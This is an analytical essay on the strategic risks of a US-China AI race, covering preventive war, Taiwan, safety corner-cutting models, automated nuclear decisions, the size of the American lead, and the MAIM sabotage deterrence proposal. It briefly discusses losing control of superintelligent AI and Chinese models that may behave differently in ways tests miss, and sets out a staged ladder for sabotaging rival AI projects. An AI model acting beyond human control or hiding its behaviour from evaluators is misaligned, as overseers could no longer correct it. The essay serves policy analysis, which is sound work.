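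Rendall and colleagues' third reason for doubt is that leaders may not believe the forecasts. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But a sceptical leader could still have reason to choose war. If the leader in the example thinks the collapse to 0.1 will come either next period or never, peace is the better choice only if they put the chance of collapse below one in six. Disbelief could also end abruptly, for instance if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. And as Rendall and colleagues note, leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

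They don't regard nuclear deterrence as a guarantee either. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, although it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. It is also unclear whether a strike on a rival's data centres would work, and if it wouldn't, the case for preventive war is much weaker.

### Why Taiwan keeps coming up

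In March 2025, FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, raised the concern that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI before an American lead became hard to reverse. China would then be the declining state. Taiwan is an obvious place for China's fear of falling behind to lead to war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into fighting.

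Powell's article helps explain why a compromise would be hard. States can often bargain peacefully over land that affects their future strength if each small concession shifts the balance only a little. Bargaining is harder over something like a mountain pass, which makes whoever gets it much stronger at once. Taiwan's chip industry is more like the pass, because the supply of computing power would change suddenly if China took control of the factories or a war wrecked them.

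Nuclear deterrence is also weaker here than against an invasion of China or the United States. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. He lists Taiwan among the issues that could set off such a crisis. He adds that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, although the United States could make those forces harder to hit.

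However, this argument works best if Beijing expects a decisive American lead in several years' time. If superintelligence were only months away, an attack on Taiwan might cut off new chips too late to matter, since those American companies had already installed would keep working, and if it were decades away, China would have no need to hurry. The argument is also deduced from theory, and so far there is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way. Rendall and colleagues, who share the worry about Taiwan, doubt that China is trying to race to superintelligence at all.

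### Is uncertainty more dangerous than speed?

Governments can also end up at war because they disagree about who would win. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Fearon explains in his 1995 article that Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans, and that the Russians would have had no reason to take its word.

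AI makes it easier for rival states to misjudge their relative strength, so both could expect to win a war. Analysts can't count algorithmic insights the way they count missiles in satellite photographs, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI ability as imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

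The political scientist Sarah Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and fairly openly, because she thinks governments could then use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would misread each other less often. The openness she wants would let governments and competing firms observe things like test results and the scale of training runs, but would not require publishing everything.

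Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Institutions that need years to agree on safety standards can't keep up with progress that fast. Kreps, by contrast, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the period of uncertainty she wanted to shorten would last decades.

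Openness doesn't always make crises less likely, though Kreps is right that ignorance has caused some. Kreps's proposal works best when the information revealed is reassuring. In the worked example, both sides know the odds exactly, and the declining state attacks because of what it knows. Powell gives the historical case of Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and became readier to fight as it grew more certain. If a lab's published results convinced a rival government that it would be helpless next year, openness would have given that government a motive to strike.

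She also admits that openness has its own problem, since a state that reveals its progress loses out if its rival hides its own. The labs are already cautious about revealing their progress. Anthropic, for instance, withheld from the public much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress had doubled. Brundage's worry about fast progress and Kreps's worry about secrecy therefore both apply.

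### Cutting corners to finish first

A race could end in disaster even if nobody attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this might happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

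Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on talent rather than recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. If there are *n* teams and none knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses

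*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. Once safety has dropped below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves it. The table applies the formulas to a case with full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

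In the model, a race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more competitors and, surprisingly, when they know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay in front, while a leader that is far ahead can be careful. The race is always safest when competitors don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, where each competitor knows only its own capability, if enmity is low and cutting precautions helps a competitor win. In other circumstances, public knowledge can be more dangerous.

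Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and talent matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages illustrate the incentives and are not predictions. The model assumes that winning is highly valuable and that every team knows how much danger it is accepting. It also leaves out that labs might learn about a hazard from each other and become more careful, which is a strong argument for sharing safety research even if sharing details of progress is risky. Coming second is less harmful where adoption is slow. A government that doubts the forecasts has little reason to take the risk, and one with a secure nuclear deterrent can better tolerate a rival's success,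 which corresponds to lower enmity in the model.

Still, companies behave somewhat as the model predicts. Brundage reported in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers had days or weeks to examine a new AI model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

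Rendall and colleagues treat losing control of AI as the third danger of a race, alongside being overtaken and going to war. They quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. In the model, those officials would be players with very high enmity.

### Automated weapons and nuclear decisions

Corner-cutting can cause a war when armed forces put unreliable systems in charge of weapons. Brundage describes a possible "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market flash crash of 2010. One side's automated defences react to a perceived threat, and the other side's systems respond. Serious fighting is then under way before any leader understands what has happened, too quickly for a telephone hotline to be of much use.

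The greatest danger is that governments will extend automation to nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which would make it more tempting to let a machine order the launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might decide more rationally than a frightened person. But it might also miss something people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might trick it, and officers who have come to trust its advice may not notice.

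Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and two years later Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Large, well-hidden arsenals make such promises easier to keep, because a government that is sure some of its weapons would survive an attack can take time to find out whether a warning is real. Smaller nuclear states may not have that confidence, and Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Keeping a human in the decision may not be enough, because an officer who has a few minutes to confirm a machine's recommendation, and no independent way to check it, can exercise little judgement.

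## How large is the American lead over China, and would a lead be decisive?

How much danger the United States should accept to stay ahead of China depends on how large its lead is and what it could do with it. In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best public American ones by roughly two to eight months, while the United States had perhaps nine times as much computing power for AI. American officials treat the lead as vital. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, as Quaggin reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). A lead of a few months probably helps a lot with hacking, but much less with weapons that have to be manufactured.

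### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually express the gap in time. They take the best Chinese or open-weight model and look up when an American model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot, and found a lag of 93 days on 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so measuring just after a big Chinese release gives a small gap.

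On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, opinions differed widely on how far China lagged behind the US. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, overturning the "conventional wisdom" that it was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Analysts cited by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought the gap could narrow to weeks. Yet in April the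 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested DeepSeek V4, another leading Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested K3 on hacking. One test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. They also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 never took over the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A model can therefore be close to the frontier on a general index and still be well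 behind at hacking, which matters in war.

The gap in hacking has stayed at about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model performed about as well as one Anthropic had released in June. In July, the institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

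Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, and public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests are better evidence of how a model will handle something new. Percentages can also mislead, because when several models score close to the maximum, a small difference can represent months of work. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

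These estimates also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's recent acceleration is clearest in models it has not released, so the American lead may be longer than estimated. Chinese labs may be holding models back as well.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models, but the published ratios measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report where AI chips have gone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries and, separately, their leading labs. Anthropic cites one forecast that depends on future policy and another that covers only two chipmakers.

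| Ratio, US to China | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 to 1 | Location of AI computing power delivered since 2022: 72 percent in the US, about 10 percent in China | Bogaart and colleagues |
| About 9 to 1 | AI computing power of the two countries | Parrack |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
| About 11 to 1 | Computing power available to each country if the US tightens its restrictions | Anthropic |
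| 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Projected output of Nvidia and Huawei: Huawei makes 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 | Anthropic |

The comparison of Nvidia with Huawei is most useful for judging China's ability to make its own chips. It is a poor guide to what Chinese labs can use, because they also get American chips, legally or by smuggling, and rent time on them abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, and figures based on where chips are located leave those data centres out of China's share. The ratio of 11 to 1 is for a future in which Washington has changed its policy, so it isn't evidence about today's lead.

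It may seem odd that a country with nine times the computing power is only months ahead. Some rough arithmetic helps to explain this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level is:

lag in years = log₁₀(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute)

A Chinese lab with equally good algorithms and 3.5 times less computing power would be about six and a half months behind, close to Epoch's average of seven months. The match may be partly luck, since Chinese labs also lose time when American labs keep algorithms secret and gain time by copying American models. But it suggests that the lag depends more on the ratio between individual labs than on the ratio between countries. By the same arithmetic, a 12-month lead requires ten times as much effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires a hundred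 times as much.

The American lead in chips would be harder for China to overcome than the lead in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. Even if China's capacity grew at that pace, it would need about two years and five months to reach the present American level, and the American total would have grown by then.

### Whose models do people use?

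American companies make the best models, but many American businesses run Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China jointly reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, although much of that use was hard to track. Businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models, and the chairmen saw no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of a possible competitor, Ergo, which by Raschka's measure is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

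Airbnb told the investigators that Alibaba's Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the food-delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use Chinese AI.

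The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through small American telephone networks before the US government paid to have it removed. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison probably overstates the difficulty. DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one model that it had built into a larger system, but that means changing software, without replacing any physical equipment. The Chinese government also can't switch off a model that Airbnb runs on servers in the United States. The chairmen's more serious worry is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

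How fast each country puts AI to work at home matters at least as much for the balance of power, but there is less evidence about this. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, the United States leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in the number of notable models, by 50 to 30. China leads in scientific publications and in robots. Its lead in robots may leave it better placed to use AI in factories, even though it is behind in models.

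### The case that a lead would be decisive

Some writers think AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of about 100 hours. Iraq lost to guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better sensors, which the Iraqis could have understood but which were a few decades more advanced than their own equipment.

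If superintelligence produces a century of military progress per decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, a three-year lead equals thirty years of ordinary progress, which is about the gap he has in mind when he compares it to the 1991 Gulf War. The current American lead of seven months would equal only about six years. Equipment six years newer than the enemy's is an advantage, but it rarely produces a victory like the one in 1991. So even if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, the current lead would be too short to repeat the Gulf War.

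He also expects the economy to grow by perhaps tens of percent a year as AI and robots automate labour. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade, while one that grows by 3 percent becomes a third larger. The faster-growing country could then outspend the other. But this route to dominance takes years, and the slower country would have to fail to copy the faster one for most of that time.

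In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and so on. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei offers this as an analogy and doesn't derive it from anything, but it suggests a gap of about five centuries, far more than the thirty years that Aschenbrenner's rate implies for the same lead.

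A country might dominate through quantity, even if its models are no better than its rival's. Parrack points out that with nine times the computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research. If the United States matched that half-unit, it would have 8.5 of its nine units left for other uses, 17 times what China had left. This assumes that Americans have to match China's research only once. If four American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would fall only to 14.

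Anthropic's May 2026 paper on 2028 describes a lead that builds up over time. It divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in their companies and public services.
- Global distribution: whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

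Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important front in the competition because better models also attract more users. It expects a continuing contest for advantage and avoids describing the competition as a race with a finish line.

In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, Washington has tightened export controls and made it harder for Chinese labs to train on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Other countries align with the United States, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate with it. In the second scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries.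 The balance of power moves in China's favour.

The second scenario weakens the claim that intelligence matters most, because China gains ground with slightly worse models. Anthropic acknowledges that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in intelligence.

Its better argument is that leads compound. More chips allow a lab to run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and then better models, and those models help to build their successors. By Parrack's cautious estimate, a lab with 3.5 times as much computing power might do research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. A lead can also become more valuable without becoming longer, so a lag that was tolerable in 2024 could be dangerous in 2028. If the pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimates for Anthropic, seven months now bring as much improvement as 14 months did before.

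### From a better model to military power

To turn a better model into military power, a country has to use it to design new systems, manufacture and test them, train troops to use them and agree on how to fight with them. The enemy then looks for countermeasures. These steps took a long time before the 1991 Gulf War. The F-117 stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad had first flown in 1981, and the coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region.

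A slow step doesn't erase a head start by itself. If both countries need three years to field a new weapon, the one that starts seven months earlier also finishes seven months earlier. But a difference in speed can easily outweigh a lead of that size. If the United States needs 36 months and China needs 24, China finishes five months ahead despite starting seven months late. The follower may also save time by copying a design the leader has already tested.

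A superior model might design a much better attack drone in days, but engineers would then have to check that it still worked in bad weather and under radio jamming, and that it could tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Simulations would speed up the testing, but they can't include an enemy jammer that nobody knows about. Soldiers would need less training if the drone flew itself, but commanders would still have to decide when to trust it.

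The American lead would probably disappear in manufacturing. A new drone needs motors, batteries and explosives in large numbers, and a production line delivers only a small part of its eventual output in its first months. China has the advantage in production. Its companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones, it leads in robots, and Anthropic lists cheap and plentiful energy among China's strengths. Countermeasures would further shorten any American advantage. In Ukraine, both sides responded to radio jamming with drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect.

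Anthropic's claim that new military abilities reach the field in "weeks, not years" is more plausible for software than for hardware. Its examples are autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms, none of which requires a new vehicle. An army that already owns 100,000 suitable drones could quickly load a better swarm program onto them, though it would still have to test the program. The advantage would also depend on the drones a country already has, and the country with the best model may not have the most drones.

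Cyberattacks require no manufacturing. A model that finds a flaw can also write the program that exploits it, a small team can test the attack on a copy of the target's system, and data centres can run thousands of such efforts at once. Intelligence agencies already have specialists who know how to use the results. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users.

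A lead of a few months could therefore be very useful in hacking. An agency could use it to break into a rival's power grid or military networks and leave hidden access that might last long after the rival's models had caught up. Defenders can use the lead too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun", according to Anthropic.

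The effect of such an attack in a war is less certain. The simulated company network on which UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real military network has people who can disconnect machines, restore backups and switch to other means of communication. A successful attack might blind an army for hours or days, but the attacker would gain little unless its troops were ready to move. A lead in hacking can become useful in war within months, but it would probably need to be combined with ordinary military strength to be decisive.

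### Reasons to doubt a lasting advantage

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, an AI Frontiers article, considers hegemony through AI unlikely because it would require a breakthrough that the leader could defend. A self-improving superintelligence might be one, if rivals couldn't reproduce it in time. But so far rivals have matched every advance within about a year, and they can shorten the delay through theft or by training on the outputs of the leader's models. Parrack, who thinks the American position is strong, calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight.

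The United States and China also lead in different fields. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticises the belief in Washington that chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier models will secure lasting American dominance. A country's power over a rival depends on what the rival cannot do without. China needs advanced chips, which gives Washington leverage now, but the United States can't turn AI designs into large numbers of weapons without factories, materials and electricity. A lead in models would overcome this weakness only if AI sped up industrial construction as much as it sped up research.

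Each country could even lose influence by succeeding in building AGI. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and examines how the United States and China might each lose power as well as gain it. Amodei's proposals carry both possibilities for the United States. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, so that other countries will want to join. This could give the United States great influence over countries that need its technology, but it could also push those that don't want to meet its conditions towards Huawei's chips and Chinese open-weight models.

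China gains influence when foreign companies build on its models, even if they pay nothing. But it could lose customers who distrust those models, and a shortage of chips may make it hard to run AI for other countries as well as at home. AI could also weaken either the United States or China from within by putting people out of work faster than the government could respond, which is why Anthropic counts resilience as a front in the competition.

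Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence applies even to a large lead, although contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands. If it mainly spread those abilities, the leading country would gain little safety from its lead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce "impenetrable missile defense", which would let the leading country threaten a nuclear rival without fear of retaliation. Such a defence would need huge numbers of sensors and interceptors, and the rival would see much of the construction and could build more missiles. Aschenbrenner also expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence "rapidly and repeatedly". If so, no single advantage would last long, and the leading country would have to exploit each one almost at once, against an opponent that might still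 have a few working warheads.

A nuclear arsenal can't stop a rival from stealing secrets, winning export markets or arming its allies with better weapons. A lead in AI could therefore still change the balance of influence a great deal.

### What would show that a lead is decisive?

If China's lag on private tests grew to well over a year, and American forces repeatedly fielded new AI-designed equipment in less time than that lag, Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War would become much more plausible. The equipment would have to include large quantities of new hardware, because loading a new program onto existing drones would show only that software can be updated quickly.

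The importance of a lead also depends on how long the advantage lasts once an opponent starts adapting. Military exercises could test this by giving one team the newest model and the other a model seven months older, with both free to adapt. If the team with the older model still lost after months of trying countermeasures, the lead would matter more than its length suggests. If that team recovered within weeks, as drone makers in Ukraine often have, even a long series of leads might never produce dominance. Some exercises should also give the teams unequal numbers of copies of their models, since the American advantage in computing power may matter more than the advantage in models.

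Evidence that an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence would have to be much stronger, and it would probably stay secret. A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly the whole arsenal at once, so tracking one submarine, or winning a simulated war against a rival that behaves as expected, wouldn't be enough.

Mythos has already provided a small real-world test of whether a lead is decisive. From April 2026 American companies had models that were far better at hacking than anything a Chinese lab had released, and by the end of the year an open-weight Chinese model had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5. Hacking is the field where a lead should be quickest to exploit, but this lead of about half a year produced no visible shift in power between the two countries. There is no public evidence that Beijing made concessions because of it, though the United States may not have sought any,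 and any secret use of the lead would be hard to see from outside.

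## Would states sabotage or attack a rival's AI project?

A government that fears falling behind in AI could sabotage only its rival's AI project, instead of accepting this or going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that relies on the threat of such sabotage. States already break into each other's networks, so some covert sabotage is likely if the stakes keep rising. It is much less certain that sabotage could stop a determined superpower, or that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

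### The argument for MAIM

Most AI projects wouldn't provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are concerned with destabilising ones, which could let one state dominate the others or which their makers might fail to control. Their main example is AI research automated so fully that hardly any humans are involved. If that made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a country that started a few months ahead could end up years ahead.

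A rival would have reason to act before the project finished, because success would leave it facing a state that might be able to disable its nuclear weapons, and failure could produce an AI that nobody controlled, which would threaten the rival too. As with preventive wars, promises wouldn't help, because nothing could hold the winner to them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

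The rival could respond in stages and move to a harsher one only if the milder ones failed:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly spoil a training run, so that the model comes out worse than it should.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

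Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks would work because frontier AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too big and hot to bury easily. Their chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and security at most labs is lax. If every government expects its rivals to exploit these weaknesses, none should try to dominate the others.

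### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They also recommend steps to make the standoff safer. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and agree roughly how a response would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Eventually they would allow mutual inspections.

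Evidence for the prediction is not evidence for the recommendation. Sabotage could become common and still be a terrible basis for policy.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. He multiplies these to get about 25 percent, which he treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the first two estimates alone imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay, and 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

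The 70 percent is a forecast of what China will come to believe. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most reports, Chinese experts don't think China is nearing a moment of profound disadvantage, and they care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's government doesn't expect to be dominated, it has no reason to risk an attack.

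### What would make the threat work?

A threat deters only if the other side can tell what it must not do, expects to be caught and stopped if it goes ahead, and is better off complying. Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions much better than MAIM does.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see what is happening | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight. | Large data centres are visible. Better algorithms and the purpose of a training run are not. |
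| Everyone knows the limit | Launching a nuclear attack crosses it. | Governments have agreed on none, and labs approach full automation gradually. |
| The threat can be carried out | Enough weapons would remain after a first strike to devastate the attacker. | Sabotage might only delay the project. |
| Complying is safe | A state that doesn't attack has little reason to expect retaliation, although false alarms have occurred. | A harmless project can look dangerous, and a state that holds back may lose to one that cheats. |

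Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by nuclear standards. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, because a lab that expects sabotage from somebody has reason to hold back. This argument is sound but incomplete, because they also want states to signal growing alarm through early, mild attacks, and the signal fails if the victim takes the attack for a software fault or blames the wrong country.

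They have a reasonable answer to the complaint about limits, which is that deterrence can work with a vague threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. However, the same example is a reason to doubt MAIM, because the American threat could also deter China from attacking a data centre, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

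Events in 2026 showed that even the clearest of the proposed limits is hard to apply. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was not full automation, but each further step towards it may look too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". When OpenAI's agents were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a foreign intelligence service that could see only their electricity use could not have told whether they were doing mathematics or designing the next model.

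*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of superintelligence, also points out a circularity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like an inspection to know when to make the threat. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to observe, but this would also block many useful projects. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that earlier limits may be necessary if automated research moves too fast, but they expect inspections to help enforce those limits, so the circularity remains.

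### How often would a state strike by mistake?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons rivals might misjudge each other's progress. Rivals who count chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A dozen or more American labs, some working at several sites, are hard to monitor. And spying can provoke the other side, especially because an agent who measures a lab's progress can also steal its secrets.

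He suggests that the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. His example of the opposite error is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms would be so common. Suppose 5 percent of a rival's advanced projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies detect 80 percent of them but also raise an alarm over 10 percent of harmless projects. Suppose also that the government strikes if it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 20 percent.

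Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are real bids and 950 are harmless. The agencies raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so:

chance that an alarm is real = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent

The government follows its own rule perfectly and strikes after every alarm, but about 70 percent of the alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. It also misses ten real bids.

| Quality of observation | Real bids detected | Harmless projects that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Strikes per 1,000 projects |
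|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 80% | 20% | 17% | None |
| Original case | 80% | 10% | 30% | 135, of which 95 hit harmless projects |
| Detects more real bids | 95% | 10% | 33% | About 143, of which 95 hit harmless projects |
| Fewer false alarms | 80% | 1% | 81% | About 50, of which about 10 hit harmless projects |
| Strikes only if two independent checks agree | 64% | 1% | 77% | About 42, of which about 10 hit harmless projects |

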